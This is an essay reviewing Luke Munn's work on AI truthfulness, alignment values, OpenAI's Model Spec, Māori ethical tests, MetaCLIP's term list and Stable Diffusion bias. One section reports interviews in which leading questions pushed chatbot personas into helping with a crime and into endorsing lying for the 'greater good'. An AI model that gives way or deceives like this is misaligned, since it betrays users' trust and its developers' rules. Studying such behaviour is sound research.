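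By late 2026, models differed widely in how readily they guessed. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guessed, instead of admitting that it didn't know, on the questions it failed to answer correctly. The firm reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). These are shares of each model's failures, so they don't show which model is right most often. The wide spread undermines a general charge of overconfidence, but it fits the idea of operationalization rather well, since it suggests that developers' choices affect how often a model admits ignorance.

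### Two remedies and a Greek word

OpenAI complained that there was "currently no source of truth" for training ChatGPT. Munn and colleagues think it is naive to hope for one and suggest two other directions. The first is to make producing truth more social, for example by having people and machines check facts together, or by having one model criticize another's work. They admit that this alone could slide into the relativism of conspiracy theorists. So they also want to give the model something outside its text to test claims against, such as a simulated world to act in or a check for logical consistency.

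The second remedy has since worked well in mathematics. "Truth machines" said that a predictive model "has no procedure for verification" and found it hard to tell whether models reasoned through proofs or recycled old ones. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* In November a startup's AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. The model could not have recycled a finished proof of the conjecture, because no dataset contained one. A separate program can check both proofs step by step.

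The paper's doubt about proofs has therefore not held up well, but it was right that help would come from a link to external reality, which the proof checker provides. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, and most questions put to a chatbot have no such checker.

The paper closes with Michel Foucault's lectures on *parrhesia*, a Greek term for frank speech. In the ideal case, a subordinate tells a ruler an unwelcome truth and risks punishment for it. A chatbot risks nothing, and OpenAI trained it to sound like a customer assistant. Munn and colleagues conclude that designers should attend to the setting as well as the model. They note that a novelist can tolerate more invention than a hospital, where a model should defer to other authorities when it reaches its limits. This advice is practical, but their warning that under the present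 arrangement models can only generate "truths of convenience, profit, and domination" goes too far, because the paper's own appendix shows ChatGPT correctly stating that the black box is orange.

### A language model on the couch

The same three authors had already studied how InstructGPT responds to being told to be good. *Structured Like a Language Model* (Magee, Arora and Munn, 2022; refereed version in *Big Data & Society*, November 2023) treats the model as a subject for psychoanalysis. They don't think the model is conscious, but they argue that pretending it has a personality lets researchers interpret tone and evasion, which bias scores leave out.

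Munn and his co-authors borrow Freud's division of the mind into id, superego and ego. The text-trained model is the id, full of what people have written. Human feedback is the superego, which rewards some impulses and represses others. The prompt, the settings and OpenAI's live moderation make up the ego, which has to deal with whatever the user types.

For the interviews, the researchers built a chatbot on the messaging service Discord and copied the earlier conversation into each new prompt, so that the bot seemed to remember it. After some loose conversations, they set up three characters, one for each of OpenAI's aims. Zhang was helpful, Ali was truthful and Maria avoided harm. Each interview opened with the same script, which included a request for consent. Two of the researchers then questioned each bot, trying to get it to agree to a series of small points that would end in a contradiction.

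They usually found one. Zhang refused to help with a crime, then gave way as the interviewer added conditions. Ali insisted that it had been "in class last week" and that no scenario could justify deception. It later agreed that a chatbot might lie in rare cases and, unprompted, gave the greater good as a reason. Maria came to accept that keeping a friend's secret was harmful and chose to tell the truth even if that caused greater harm. Magee and colleagues call this transference, because the bot's commitment moves from the rules of its training to the person in front of it. They also noticed feelings of their own and held debriefing sessions after long conversations.

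The interviews show that the three aims conflict and that a patient user could play them off against each other, but they can't show that human feedback caused this. The interviewers acknowledge that their questions were leading. Nobody put the same questions to plain GPT-3, which might also have agreed with an interviewer because people in written interviews often do. Ouyang and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that labelers put helpfulness first during training. The same researchers thought the model's greatest limitation might be that it usually followed instructions even when harm could result. The labeling instructions explain the behavior better than psychoanalysis does, although the psychoanalytic description is vivid.

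### Whose values?

Munn doesn't appear to have published a separate paper on alignment, so his view of whose values a model is aligned with has to come from "Truth machines" and "Structured like a language model". In his view, an aligned model reflects the judgement of many people with very unequal power. Web writers supply the training text and labelers rank the model's answers, but OpenAI decides what the ranking is for. "Truth machines" concludes that corporate values and user preference largely govern the outcome. "Structured like a language model" finds the same priorities in the labeling instructions, which tell labelers to settle borderline cases by choosing the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

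OpenAI's researchers had conceded much of this. In a section called "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues name their labelers, themselves and OpenAI's customers as sources of the model's preferences, and say they don't claim that any of these are the right source. They add that no system can match everyone's preferences at once, and that a customer may want a model that keeps people on a platform longer than is good for them. Munn and his co-authors argue that this is how the product works, not just a limitation for later research to fix.

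Few alignment researchers have been as explicit as Ouyang and colleagues. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and found that 79% never say what they mean by values, 82% use preferences as a stand-in, and 91% name no particular group whose values the model should follow. These percentages are less reliable than they look. The reviewers agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, which is modest after allowing for chance. They also found the papers by following citations to four well-known works, most of them about learning from human preferences or feedback, so their sample was likely to include many papers that use preferences. Even so, with 91% of papers naming no particular group, the field is far from having dealt with Munn's question.

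Using preferences this way loses the reasons behind them. One labeler may reject an answer as cruel and another as long-winded, but both objections lower the same reward model score. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), on which the review builds, argues that researchers should stop treating preferences as the basis of alignment.

Thilo Hagendorff, whom Munn criticized in 2022 for his faith in technical fixes, agrees that alignment is not neutral and welcomes this. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) argues that training a model to be harmless and honest will make it lean left. Harm avoidance and fairness matter most to liberals, he says, while loyalty, authority and tradition hardly figure in developers' guidelines. An honest model will also contradict people who deny climate change. He concludes that researchers who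 want to remove this "bias" are arguing against alignment itself.

Hagendorff is right that a model can't be neutral between a true claim and a false one. But he judges left and right by ethical theories that put harm avoidance first and finds that the left does better, which is close to assuming the conclusion. He also admits that many studies of political bias use poor methods. And a model could be honest about the climate without leaning left on taxes. He defends some of the values in aligned models but doesn't explain why a few companies should choose them for everyone, which is what worries Munn.

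OpenAI now publishes its choices in the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 29, 2026, organizes the document around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Most of these resemble the five principles that Munn mocked in 2022, but justice is missing from the headings and faithfulness to intent is new. The update also moves somewhat away from presenting the model as a customer assistant, since it calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant", as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

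The Spec is an improvement on 2022, when researchers settled hard cases in a chat room, because outsiders now have a text to argue with. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained within days that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report.

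The Spec is also fairly clear about who decides. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI writes it and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. In March, OpenAI had said in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wanted AI that more people can "help shape". Under "care" in the new Spec, OpenAI asks the model to attend to the circumstances of people who are affected by it without using it, but these people have no place in the chain of command.

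## Judging AI by other values: the Five Tests and the Unmaking AI toolkit

In *The five tests*, Munn (2023) had already proposed a way of judging AI that starts with the communities AI affects. He borrowed it from Sir Hirini Moko Mead, a Māori anthropologist and historian who devised it to help Māori reach a view on new and contentious issues.

Munn thinks AI needs outside standards because he traces its present values to a colonial history and to the narrow culture of Silicon Valley, whose "wealthy white male engineers" spread their outlook around the world with their products. He argues that developers who keep drawing on the same ideas can't undo the inequality those ideas produce. He relies on other scholars' histories of computing and doesn't trace any one value from a colonial source into a working system. A later paper does at least show what a narrow culture looks like in one model's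 training data.

### Half a million terms

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match pictures with words from 400 million captioned images. Outsiders don't know exactly what those images were. Meta's version, MetaCLIP, came with a public list of 500,000 terms. Munn and Badri (2025), in *Culture Machine*, read through the list to see what would count as culture in Meta's model.

The developers explain how the list works on the project page for its successor, *Meta CLIP 2*. They compiled the terms from Wikipedia and WordNet, an English dictionary database. They then threw out every image whose caption contained none of them. Finally, they capped the number of images per term, so that images of cats wouldn't crowd out images of the Taipei 101 tower.

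Munn and Badri sorted the file alphabetically in a spreadsheet and looked through it by hand for recurring themes. A language detector found more than 110 languages in the first 100,000 entries, but nearly two-thirds of those entries were in English, and many languages had only a dozen or so. More than 300 terms contain the word "history", and these cover pizza, beer and Facebook as well as countries. "War" and "history" occur together once, in the title of a book on the Peloponnesian War. About 4,000 entries begin with a year, from the 1900 Galveston hurricane to the 2026 World Cup, and most concern sport or violence. The list also includes 1,585 films and 1,320 television series, with a Western slant.

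Munn and Badri say they are studying a process rather than looking for bias. In their account, the process combines an old technique, the list, with a new one, latent space. Latent space is a kind of map with many dimensions, where training places related things close together, so a photograph of a mountain landscape ends up near the words "mountain landscape". A thing is either on a list or not, whereas a concept in latent space is only nearer to some things than to others. The Cuban missile crisis may lie close to the rest of the Cold War but also not far from Cuban jazz.

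The counts are less precise than they look. Language detectors do badly on entries of one or two words, especially names, so some of the 110 languages may be mistakes. Sorting the file probably pushed other scripts toward the end, outside the sample. Munn and Badri say that empires and revolutions barely appear, but they searched for the word "history", which would miss an entry called "French Revolution". Wikipedia usually starts the titles of sports tournaments with the year, so entries that begin with a year were bound to include a lot of sport.

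They also treat the terms as landmarks around which the model arranges everything else, but the developers use the list only to choose training images, and it plays no part in the finished model. From Munn's point of view, this may be worse. An English caption will usually contain some common word on the list, but a caption in a language with only a dozen entries may well not, and its picture is then left out of the training data. Munn and Badri's phrase for such choices, "decisions that never register as decisions", fits this very well.

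So the study supports the charge of narrowness. It doesn't test the colonial explanation, although the spread of English has a colonial history. In *MetaCLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) have since presented a successor with what they call a "worldwide" recipe. But the AI company Cohere (2026) warned that adding languages doesn't guarantee a rich representation of cultures. It found that the data developers use in the later stages of training language models loses much of its cultural diversity.

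### Mead's five tests

Mead set out the tests at the end of a book on tikanga Māori, the body of custom about the correct way to do things. He meant them for questions that tradition doesn't answer directly, such as surrogate motherhood and genetic engineering, and he expected different communities to reach different positions.

The first test is whether something breaches tapu, a state of being sacred or set apart that carries strict prohibitions. The dead are highly tapu. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori specialist in tikanga and technology, had pointed out that face recognition databases store images of the dead with those of the living, and had compared the government's collecting of headshots to the colonial collecting of Māori heads. Munn thinks a system that fails this test may deserve no further debate, although exceptional benefits might justify a breach. To build the test into a system,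 he suggests compiling a database of what is tapu and why, with the help of Māori experts. Someone would have to keep it up to date, because a place where a person has drowned is tapu only until a ceremony lifts that state. Munn is proposing a form of operationalization here, although he had been very skeptical of operationalization the year before.

The second test is whether a technology would strengthen or damage mauri, the life force of a person, place or thing. Mead's example is the transplant of a pig's heart, which may save the patient but kills the pig. For AI, Munn counts the electricity and water used, and the carbon emitted, in both training and running a model. To reach a judgement, he uses the Mauri Model, which the Māori engineer Te Kipa Kepa Brian Morgan (2004) presented as an aid to decisions about natural resources. Munn credits it to "Morgan and Brian", apparently mistaking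 one person for two.

The model rates a project's effect on the ecosystem, the hapū (a subtribe, the basic political unit), the community and the whānau (roughly, the family). Each gets a score from −2, if the project would destroy its mauri, to +2, if the project would enhance it. The participants also decide how much each one counts. In the case Munn cites,

total = 0.4 × ecosystem + 0.3 × hapū + 0.2 × community + 0.1 × whānau

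Suppose an AI tutor helps families a great deal and the community a little, makes no difference to the hapū, and draws too much water from a local river. The scores below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| | Invented score | Result with the cited weights | Result with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecosystem | −1 | −0.4 | −0.25 |
| Hapū | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Community | +1 | +0.2 | +0.25 |
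| Whānau | +2 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Total | | 0 | +0.5 |

The tutor rates as neutral under one set of weights and beneficial under the other. The judgments about what it does are the same in both cases, so whoever chooses the weights decides the verdict. Adding up the scores also lets benefits offset damage. A system that scored −2 for the ecosystem and +2 for everything else would total +0.4 even with the cited weights, which favor the ecosystem.

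Sustainable Seas Challenge's *Navigating risk within iwi hapu* describes a version in which tribes, subtribes and families do the scoring. Munn is less careful when he suggests weighting all five tests by their importance "for the AI developer and for the end-users involved". This lets developers help decide how their own work is judged, and it leaves out people who are affected by a system without using it.

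If a system seems to fail either of these tests, the third, take-utu-ea, covers how to put things right. *Take* is the breach, *utu* the response that both sides agree on, and *ea* the resolution. In Mead's example, a drug company fails to warn patients of known side effects, then accepts responsibility and compensates them. Munn admits that AI cases are seldom so clear, since many people contribute to each decision and outsiders can't see how the system reached it. A company might have to remove training data, rewrite code or pay the people it harmed. Munn doesn't expect companies to do this voluntarily, so the test depends on "hard law".

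The fourth test is to look for precedents in traditional stories and past events. In one story, Tāne climbs through the heavens to fetch three baskets that hold all knowledge, helpful and harmful. Taiuru compares data to those baskets, and Munn concludes that Māori shouldn't leave data to others. His modern precedent is Te Hiku Media, a small Māori non-profit that had put together annotated recordings of the Māori language, of the kind used to build speech recognition. When an American technology company offered to buy them, Te Hiku refused because it wanted to keep Indigenous knowledge and help revive the language. Keeping control of such data hasn't ruled out useful technology. *Tikanga in technology* (Whaanga, Hudson and Anderson, 2025), whose wider team included people from Te Hiku, reports that Māori speech-to-text is now accurate enough to be the most economical way to digitize spoken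 text.

The last test is a set of principles for cases that the other tests don't settle. Under three of them, a system should help people support their relatives (whanaungatanga), encourage care for others (manaakitanga) and leave people's standing (mana) intact. Noa concerns whether a community can come to see a new thing as ordinary, and tika concerns whether the thing is right. For noa, Munn suggests an education campaign that includes listening to the community's concerns. A company could easily turn that into publicity for a decision it had already made.

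### The tests against Munn's own objections

Munn had complained that AI ethics principles are vague, that developers ignore them and that breaking them carries no penalty. The tests address vagueness best, at least at the start. An engineer can separate pictures of the dead from pictures of the living, and an outsider can check that this was done. A general commitment to privacy would probably not have led anyone to do it. But tika covers whatever is "ethically, culturally, spiritually, and medically right", which is as vague as beneficence. The tests also set no penalties of their own.

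Munn expects critics to call his method improvised and incomplete, and he agrees. He replies that products and policies improve by trial and comparison, so version 0.2 need only be slightly more equitable or sustainable than version 0.1, and that "perfect is the enemy of good." This is reasonable, but Lundgren could defend ethical guidelines in the same way, and Munn did not show ethical principles the same patience.

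Munn takes co-option more seriously. A company could add a Māori term or two to its existing values and enjoy the prestige. He answers that practical redesign must go together with "decolonizing", meaning slower reflection on power and lasting changes to how an organization works. A company that only wanted the prestige would skip this part, and he offers no way to prevent that.

### Māori authority over AI

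Before Munn's paper came out, Taiuru had applied all five tests to AI in an essay for the Global AI Ethics Institute (2022). An interview with Google's chatbot LaMDA prompted the essay, in which Taiuru considers what would follow if a sentient AI identified as Māori. Munn uses tapu to rule systems out, whereas Taiuru finds that the AI would itself be tapu, and that it passes because the deities connected with it don't conflict. It would also have a mauri, which comes from its developers and its Māori data and needs protection. Taiuru cites two kinds of precedent: ancestors who changed into objects and other species, and the legal personality New Zealand has granted to the Whanganui River and the Te Urewera region. Taiuru leaves questions about family, land and succession for tribes and families to discuss.

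Taiuru and Munn asked different questions, so their results don't conflict. But nobody could have predicted either result from the wording of the tests, which depend on the judgement of people who know tikanga. Taiuru also read Munn's draft, and Munn made minor changes to his explanations of Māori terms.

Who has the authority to make these judgements is the harder question, and *Māori algorithmic sovereignty* (Brown, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) answers it more directly than Munn does. It argues that Māori law and governance should cover any algorithm that uses Māori data, or that is applied to Māori people or to environments in which Māori have rights. It bases this claim on Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. The treaty's second article recognized the chiefs' control over their taonga, or treasured possessions, and the Waitangi Tribunal, which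 examines Māori grievances under the treaty, has accepted that data can be taonga.

Brown and colleagues build on six existing principles for Māori data: authority, relationships, obligations, collective benefit, reciprocity and guardianship. Under guardianship, Māori decide which data is tapu and which is open, whereas in Munn's version a developer consults Māori experts and then builds the database. Brown and colleagues also define "colonising bias" as prejudice or injustice against an Indigenous group that results from colonization and leads to negative outcomes for that group. Researchers could look for this bias in a particular algorithm, though proving the cause would be hard. New Zealand law already partly supports Māori governance of data, since a 2022 act requires the government's statistician to engage with Māori communities when collecting data. It's less clear how Māori governance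 could bind an American company that trains a model on text from the web.

The best evidence that any of this work changes developers comes from a project at Te Rau Aroha marae, a Māori communal meeting place. The visiting computer scientists wanted to start by digitally capturing the meeting house. As a test, the marae's leaders first gave them a local story about the navigator Tama Rereti. They would get access to the house and its family histories only if they treated the story with enough understanding and care. They passed, and built a detailed virtual copy of the house. Whaanga and colleagues report that Māori members of the team used to be the ones who raised questions about sharing and controlling data, and that the technologists now raise them too.

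This is the team's own account, without before-and-after measurements, and the project followed its own process rather than Munn's paper. But it suggests that being able to withhold something developers want, as the marae could, is a better defense against co-option than reflection on power. No company appears to have published a product assessment based on Munn's version of the tests.

### Taking an image model apart

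Munn's other practical project aims to help people understand a system before they judge it. In *Unmaking AI Imagemaking*, Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) suggest investigating the "ecosystem", data and output of a program that makes pictures from written prompts. They try this on Stable Diffusion, released in 2022.

The ecosystem is the set of organizations, money and users around a model. A research group at a Munich university, the German non-profit LAION and the London company Stability AI developed Stable Diffusion together, and anyone can download and modify it. Enthusiasts have made a huge number of versions, many of them devoted to anime, pornography and fantasy heroines. Munn and colleagues compare Stable Diffusion to a wild west and its rival Midjourney to a high-end gallery. Their best observation, which nobody could make from the images alone, is that this openness lets Stability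 AI distance itself from what people do with the model, since the license makes users responsible.

The training data came from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion links to web images with their captions. Munn and colleagues found copyrighted pictures in it, millions of works by artists and photographers, and links to racist material and pornography. For later rounds of training, the developers kept only images with a high predicted "aesthetic" score. Oil paintings consistently scored among the highest, so artists who had never agreed to take part helped to set the model's style. The researchers also complain that their field looks down on work with data. When they checked, the LAION-5B paper had 353 citations, while a paper from the same year on the image model DALL-E 2 had 1,695.

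To study the output, they prompted two versions of Stable Diffusion for images of lawyers and nurses. The lawyers were all men in suits or gowns. In the older version they all appeared white, while the newer one included several men of color. The nurses were all women, mostly white, young and classically beautiful.

The grid of nine female nurses is good evidence that the model draws women more often than men, but it can't show whether the model exaggerates the imbalance among real nurses or copies it. A model that drew women half the time would produce nine in a row about once in 512 attempts. One that drew women 90% of the time, which is not far from their share of real nurses in many countries, would do so 39% of the time. The nurses' youth and beauty are harder to explain as copying. Munn and colleagues also worded the nurse prompt differently for each version, which makes the two hard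 to compare.

Munn and colleagues say they want to start a longer discussion more than to prove bias. For proof, they point to Luccioni and colleagues, who analyzed more than 96,000 images from three models and found that white people and men were overrepresented. Larger studies can also connect the training data to the generated images, which Munn and colleagues examine separately. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) marked people throughout an earlier LAION dataset with more than 276 million boxes and added labels for perceived gender and race or ethnicity, to study the data's role in models' biases. Few classes or community groups could attempt that, but anyone with a laptop can ask an image model for nine nurses.

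### The workshop and the cards

Munn and new collaborators have since tried to make the method easier still. They ran a workshop with partners from Microsoft, Google and Canva at a conference in Brisbane on December 1, 2024. The announcement, ADM+S Centre's *Unmaking AI* (2024), from an Australian research center on automated decision-making, described a "no tech" afternoon of three and a half hours that required no prior knowledge. According to ADM+S Centre's *Unmaking AI Workshop* (2024), participants picked cards marked Action, Reflection or Contemplation from a deck called HelloAI and discussed questions ranging from accessibility and authorship to gender and race. This was a much lighter exercise than the one Munn and colleagues described in 2023, because an afternoon without devices leaves little room for the long prompting sessions they had called necessary.

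The University of Queensland lists the *Unmaking AI Design Cards*, which Munn published with Awais Hameed Khan in 2025, and an eight-author paper on the workshop. *Unmaking AI* (Munn, Magee and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in the journal *Critical AI* in October 2025, uses the same three-part method and the Stable Diffusion case.

The ADM+S Centre says the workshop's materials "have sparked ideas for future applications". No published account appears to report what participants learned or did differently afterwards. Researchers could test the cards much as McNamara and colleagues tested the ACM's code of ethics. Half of a group could use the cards while the other half read an ordinary article about AI bias, and both halves could then assess a model they hadn't seen.
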